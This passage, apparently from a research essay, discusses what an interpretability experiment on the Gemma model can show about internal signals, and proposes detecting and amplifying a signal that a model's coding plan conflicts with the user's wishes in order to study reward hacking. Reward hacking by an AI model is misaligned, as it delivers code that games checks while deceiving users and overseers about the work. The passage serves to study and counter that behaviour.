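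The Gemma experiment could establish only that the signal affects the answer to a later question. If that is its only effect, the model may have had the information without being able to use it while writing. If there is no signal until the question is asked, the later recognition is probably a new judgement. To study this in reward hacking, experimenters would look for a signal, before the model writes the code, that its plan conflicts with the user's wishes. They would then test whether strengthening that signal makes the model choose an honest solution.
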